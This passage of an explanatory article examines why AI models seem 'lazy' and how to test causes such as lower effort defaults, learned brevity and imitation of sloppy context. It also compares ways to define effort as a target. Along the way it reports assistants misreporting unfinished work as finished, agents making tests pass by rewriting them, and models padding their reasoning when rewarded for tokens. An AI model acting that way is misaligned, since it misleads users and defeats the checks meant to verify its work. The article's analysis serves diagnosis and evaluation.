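| Change the cue | Little change | Little change | Better | Little change |
| Earlier version | Better if new weights brought the habit | Same weights do equally well under equal settings | Depends on how each version responds to the cue | Same |

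Some of the explanations predict the same results. Learned brevity and imitation both persist when testing moves from the product to the API, so only changing the cue can tell them apart. A comparison with the earlier version would show no difference if the brevity is a long-standing habit or if the impression is mistaken.

More than one explanation can also apply at once. If an operator adds a December date to the system prompt and the model writes less because of it, the shorter output results from both a product change and imitation. The API comparison would show a gap, and changing the date would close it. When two causes seem plausible, the experimenter should test four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both together.

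### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer asks a coding assistant to add documentation to all 30 functions in a file. It documents 18 and reports that it has finished. She believes the assistant has become lazy since last month, so she saves the request, writes a script that counts documented functions, and runs the request 100 times under each condition.

| Condition | Complete answers out of 100 |
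|---|---|
| Product at its default, medium effort | 58 |
| Same, with an explicit request for all 30 | 64 |
| API at its default, high effort | 91 |
| API at medium effort | 60 |
| Product at high effort | 89 |
| Product at medium effort, May date instead of December | 61 |
| Product at medium effort, sloppy comments tidied | 57 |
| Previous model version, API, medium effort | 62 |

With rates near 60 percent and 100 runs each, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 14 points. The first result shows that her bad answer was no fluke. The explicit request may have helped a little or not at all.

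At their default settings, the API did 33 points better than the product, far more than chance would explain. But the API defaulted to high effort and the product to medium. At medium effort the API did about as badly as the product, and at high effort the product did about as well as the API. Had she not compared them at the same setting, she might have concluded that the company was giving subscribers a worse model. Neither the date nor the comments made a detectable difference, and the previous version did no better at the same setting.

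She then finds a release note from three weeks earlier saying that the product's default had changed from high to medium, and concludes that a product change caused the omissions. She was right that the assistant was doing less than last month, but not because its weights had changed. As with Claude Code's lower default, the omissions were lazy only in the behavioral sense.

Her comparison at medium effort, 58 against 60, does not rule out a further disadvantage of up to about 16 points in the product. Kaplan recommends stating such a bound whenever a test finds no change. If the API had scored 75 at medium effort, the setting would have explained only about half of the gap, and she would have had to look for another cause, such as the system prompt. She could also have saved money by using 25 runs per condition, which would have given her about an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between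 the product and the API.

### Asking the model why it stopped

Asking the assistant why it stopped at function 18 would have been much quicker, but its reply could have been wrong. If it had said that it wanted to keep the answer short, that would have suggested learned brevity, which was not the cause in the invented case.

A model produces such an explanation like any other text, by predicting what is likely to follow the question. "Why were you lazy?" makes an apology or a confession likely, accurate or not. Kaplan rules out asking the model as a way to detect drift, because the same weights that may have changed also produce its description of itself. The model that researchers trained to leave lists unfinished was no better than the control at reporting its habit.

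The model may also lack the relevant facts. It usually has no record of last month's default settings, or of whether a router sent it the request. Anthropic writes that during the Claude Code memory bug, Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". If a user had asked for its reasons, Claude could have given a fluent answer based on almost no record of them.

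Reasoning tokens written before the model stopped are somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because they were part of the text that led to the omission. If either mentions a shortage of space, the user can raise the limit and run the request again. The later explanation can suggest which condition to test first, but the user should count the completed items before believing it.

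## How to state effort as a target

A developer who wants a model that is not lazy has to write down what the model should do instead. "Try hard" will not do, because neither a training program nor a test can score it. Five targets can be scored, at least in principle:

1. **Tokens spent.** The model uses a given number of tokens.
2. **Answer length.** The reply contains a given number of words.
3. **Conditions on the result.** The result meets a list of requirements, such as documentation for every function in a file.
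4. **Worthwhile stopping.** The model continues until the expected gain from more work is worth less than its cost.
5. **Closeness to its best.** The result comes within a stated margin of the best that the same model can be shown to produce.

A token count is the easiest target to measure, because the software already records it for billing and nobody has to judge the answer. But rewarding tokens encourages the model to keep writing. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.00001 for each token. Another 1,000 tokens add 0.01, so continuing raises the expected reward even if it makes a correct answer less likely, as long as the probability falls by less than one percentage point. A model trained this way would learn to pad its reasoning and repeat its checks.

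Users see the length of an answer, but for most work it is a poor guide to effort. An agent can spend an hour repairing a program and report the repair in two sentences. Length is part of the task when the user asks for a 1,000-word essay.

Conditions describe the result the user wants and leave the model free to reach it using few tokens. If it documents all 30 functions in 2,000 tokens, it has met the target as fully as if it had used 20,000. However, somebody has to check the conditions, and those that are easy to check tend to be weak. For example, an agent can make every test pass by rewriting the tests. "The report covers the important risks" is closer to what a user wants, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a report meets it.

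The fourth target comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who around 1990 treated each computation as an action with a value. That value is the expected improvement in the agent's final decision, minus the loss from the delay, and the agent should keep computing while it is positive. The earlier rule for stopping under a length penalty has the same form. Unlike a fixed number of tokens, this target adjusts to the difficulty of the task and to what is at stake. But it requires deciding how much improvement justifies a given amount of extra computation, and the model may estimate the improvement badly.

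An Anthropic tutorial on effort suggests measuring the cost per completed task, which seems to avoid the exchange rate. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, each success costs 20 cents on average. If an attempt costs 15 cents and succeeds 90 percent of the time, each success costs about 17 cents, so the more expensive attempt is better value. This comparison assumes that the user notices every failure and loses only the price of another attempt. That assumption fails when a model reports an unfinished task as finished.

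Closeness to the model's best matches the definition of a shortfall, and it does not blame a model for work it cannot do. But somebody has to find that best. An experimenter who tries two prompts will usually find a lower best than one who tries 50, and so will judge the same model less lazy. Anthropic recommends the `max` effort setting for measuring the ceiling of Claude Fable 5.2, but warns that `max` can make Claude Opus 4.7 overthink on some tasks, so the highest setting does not always give the best result. Luck also inflates the best of many runs, so the experimenter should compare averages under each setting. A developer who applied this target to every request would pay for maximum effort on trivial ones.

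### Three answers to one task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare 40 invoices with the matching orders and report every mismatch. An evaluator has run the task many times, and the best run found ten mismatches.

For answer A, the model opens 25 of the 40 invoices, reports 7 mismatches, and pads a 900-word reply with general advice about invoicing. For answer B, the model opens all 40 and reports 9 mismatches in 150 words. For answer C, the model opens all 40 and finds all 10 mismatches, but after rechecking them repeatedly it wrongly dismisses two as rounding differences and reports 8 in 300 words.

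The evaluator requires that the assistant open every invoice, as shown in the log, and report only genuine mismatches. For the fourth target, each mismatch found is worth $2, and tokens cost 20 cents per thousand, which includes the cost of the user's waiting time. The evaluator can't tell from a finished answer what the model could have expected to gain by continuing, so the table uses each answer's value minus its cost.

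| Target | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent | 5,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 | C, B, A |
| Answer length in words | 900 | 150 | 300 | A, C, B |
| Conditions on the result | Fails | Meets both | Meets both | B and C tie, then A |
| Value minus cost | $13.00 | $15.60 | $4.00 | B, A, C |
| Closeness to the best run | 70% | 90% | 80% | B, C, A |

The five targets give five different rankings. Most users would call A the lazy answer, but it ranks first on length. Rewarding tokens would favor C, which discarded two correct findings.

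The fourth ranking depends on how much each mismatch is worth. At $2 per mismatch, A ranks above C because C's extra finding is worth less than its extra tokens cost. Above $11 per mismatch, C ranks above A. A company that loses thousands of dollars on a wrong invoice and a student practicing bookkeeping could therefore correctly rank A and C in opposite orders.

An answer's closeness score can change even if the answer doesn't. If the evaluator later finds a prompt that uncovers 12 mismatches, B's score drops from 90 percent to 75. The order of the three answers stays the same, but B would now fail if the pass mark were 80 percent.

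The conditions detect A's omission but cannot distinguish B from C. Requiring the assistant to find every mismatch would not help, because all three answers would fail and checking them would require an answer key. An agent could also meet the first condition by opening all 40 files without comparing any of them.

For a job like this, the user would do best to state the conditions first and weigh effort only when deciding how much further the model should go. She might write, "Compare all 40 invoices with their orders. List any you could not check. Recheck only differences above $500." The last sentence roughly sets how large a difference must be to justify the effort of a second look.

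### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Answer C is invented, but Anthropic's tutorial lists the same failure among the signs of too much effort. The model may reach a correct answer, keep verifying it, and then abandon it.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for conditions under which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They built five main tasks, including counting questions with distracting details, and found that some models did worse on some of them the longer they reasoned. They counted a fall in accuracy only if it exceeded 2 percent and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models remained accurate with longer reasoning, so a developer who tests only on standard benchmarks might miss the problem.

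*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning did not reliably improve answers to questions that depend on factual knowledge, and sometimes made them worse. This is plausible, since reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned. The paper also cites evidence that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, partly because errors accumulate.

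The harm from longer reasoning also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results with no clear benefit from length. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 percent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 percent, with reasoning of only about 35 to 40 tokens. The gain is small, but it came with much shorter reasoning, which a target of "more tokens" would have ruled out.

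A developer could instead aim for the right number of tokens, but models use too many on some tasks and too few on others. OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark from 2025, combines simple questions, on which long reasoning is wasteful, with hard problems that require it. None of the 33 models tested reasoned the right amount on both. Reasoning models often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without improving their answers, while large models without reasoning often did worse on the hard problems than much smaller models with it. Raising every model's token target would reduce the shortfall on hard problems but waste more tokens on simple questions.

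Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) asked whether token count reflects how well a model reasons. They gave GPT-5 and three open models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 54.3 percent of the puzzles and used an average of about 12,900 tokens on each, while Kimi K2 solved 43.8 percent and used about 36,300.

They then analyzed the open models' written reasoning on puzzles the models had solved, using a puzzle called Tents as their demonstration. Other language models split the reasoning into separate claims and recorded which claims rested on which. From this they calculated a measure of efficiency:

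efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

V is the number of claims in the reasoning, and C is the smallest number of claims that can state the solution. The entropy, H, is higher the more evenly the argument spreads across the claims. Efficiency is 0 when the argument spreads evenly over all V claims, because H then equals log V, and 1 when it spreads evenly over only C claims. With 400 claims in total, a solution of 20, and an argument spread evenly over 80, efficiency is log 5 / log 20, or about 0.54.

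The correlation between efficiency and token count was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-values imply just under 100 samples of reasoning, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.15. That range makes a strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one.

Longer reasoning contained more checking relative to the claims that supported the solution, with a correlation of 0.53. Berdoz and colleagues treat the extra checking as overhead. But a user who complains that an agent never ran the tests wants more checking, and their measure can count a sensible precaution against a model if the solution turns out not to need it. Because they looked mainly at solved puzzles, they could not tell how many mistakes the checks had prevented. Their result is a good reason not to measure reasoning quality by token counts, but it only weakly supports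 training models to check less.

### What the effort settings promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let developers choose among named levels of effort, and none promises a particular number of tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than at a higher one. It also tends to make fewer tool calls and combine several operations into one. On Claude Fable 5.2, however, the setting barely changes the length of the reply, and Anthropic tells developers to ask for a different length in the prompt. A user who judges effort by the length of the reply could therefore raise the setting and see almost no difference.

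*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that Claude Code sends the effort level to the model along with the prompt, and that the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. The level affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before returning to the user. Hallie, who works on Claude Code, writes that the level determines how thorough and certain the model needs to be before it treats the task as done, which is closest to the fourth target.

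She adds that at the default level, Claude puts about as much effort into a task as most people would want. The default is thus a tradeoff chosen for a typical user, and someone with more to lose from a mistake may need a higher level.

OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that the effort setting "guides the model on how much to think", and that models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks at every level. Its API reference says that the setting "constrains" effort on reasoning. If a model uses too many tokens at a low level, it has misjudged the task if the setting is a guide, but violated the setting if it is a constraint. OpenAI also offers a separate "pro" mode in which the model does more work at any given level, so two requests at medium effort can receive very different amounts of work.

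Google's definitions are the loosest. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* says the setting controls the maximum depth of reasoning, but calls the levels "relative guidelines". By default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, an Indonesian-language page that covers the newer Gemini 4 models, warns that a model may answer some requests without reasoning, even when the developer has set a level. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes the token budgets offered for earlier models as a soft limit.

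A complaint on Google's developer forum, *thinkingLevel*, illustrates how much reasoning can vary at a single effort level. One developer listed nine calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at low effort, on tasks he considered equally complex. Three used 125 reasoning tokens or fewer, four used between about 1,700 and 3,200, and two used almost 63,000. Six calls at medium effort all used between 674 and 1,339. The sample is small and unconfirmed, and a fault in the service could explain the two extreme calls. But if the figures are accurate, a developer could not infer from the level alone how much reasoning the model had done.

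### Obedience or fault

Suppose answer A, which skipped 15 of the 40 invoices, came from a model set to low effort. Whether the omission is a fault depends on who chose that setting and whether the user knew about it.

If she chose the low effort setting herself, knowing that it makes a model less thorough, the model did roughly as it was told. If the company chose it without telling her, the model still followed its setting, but she got less than she had reason to expect, and the company is at fault. If the model skipped the invoices at high effort when it could have done the work, the fault lies in its stopping policy.

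She asked for every mismatch, which complicates the first case. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.7 at lower effort levels limits its work to what the user asked for. By that description, low effort should remove extras but still cover all 40 invoices. However, the same page advises developers to add an explicit checklist at low effort when a task has several sections, and warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 may stop early. The tutorial lists missed instructions as a sign of too little effort. These warnings make the omission less surprising, but she still did not request it.

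A developer could settle the matter with a rule that the effort level may reduce checking and explanation, but not how many of the requested items the model completes. If the model cannot finish them all at that level, it should report which ones remain. Under this rule, A is at fault at any setting. The developer might still prefer a model that completes fewer items at low effort, but then it should tell users that "low" can mean an incomplete job as well as a less careful one.

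### Remedies for the four explanations

When Claude gets something wrong, Hallie advises users to check first whether they gave it enough context. If they did, they should ask whether it did "not know enough" or did "not try hard enough". Hallie recommends a larger model if Claude had all the context, clearly tried and still failed, and a higher effort level if it skipped a file or didn't run the tests. This is a sensible place to start, but more effort is the right remedy for only some of the causes of a skipped file.

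**If the cause is learned brevity,** the user should state the number of items or change the form of the task, such as by asking for one section at a time. The developer can add long, complete examples to the training data or reduce the length penalty. Raising the effort setting may not help much, since on some models it increases reasoning without lengthening the reply. Training on too many long examples can overcorrect, as it did with GLM-4-9B.

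If a product change caused the drop in effort, the fix is to reverse the change, or at least to set the effort level explicitly instead of relying on the default. Rewording the prompt is a poor substitute. When Claude Opus 4.7 reasons too little about a complex problem, Anthropic advises developers to raise the effort level rather than "prompting around it". But if a cap on output cut the answer off, raising the effort level makes the problem worse. OpenAI warns that a request can use all its tokens on reasoning and return nothing visible, and the customer still pays for it. It recommends that developers leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using its reasoning models. Google notes that a cap does not change how the model allocates its reasoning, so lowering the cap will not make the model fit its reasoning within the limit.

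The developer can also mistake a product change for a problem with the model. If it trains the model to write more when the real cause was a low default setting, the model may become too wordy once the default is restored.

When the model is imitating careless work, the user should remove whatever prompted the imitation by tidying the surrounding code or starting a new conversation. Scolding the model or offering it a tip adds another cue, with unpredictable effects on any one request. Switching to a larger model could backfire, since buggy code in the prompt hurt larger versions of Codex more than smaller ones. The developer should train the model to work to the same standard whatever the quality of the text around it.

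A mistaken impression requires no change to the model. The company can show the user what the model did, such as a log of the invoices it opened, and compare the results with saved ones. If it raises the default effort or rewards longer answers to quiet the complaints, it pays for tokens that nobody needed and risks the harm that excess reasoning can do. If the complaints then die down for unrelated reasons, as they may, the company could conclude that the remedy worked. Dismissing a real fault as a mistaken impression can be worse. If Anthropic had dismissed the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 as rising expectations, the memory bug would have kept deleting the model's reasoning.
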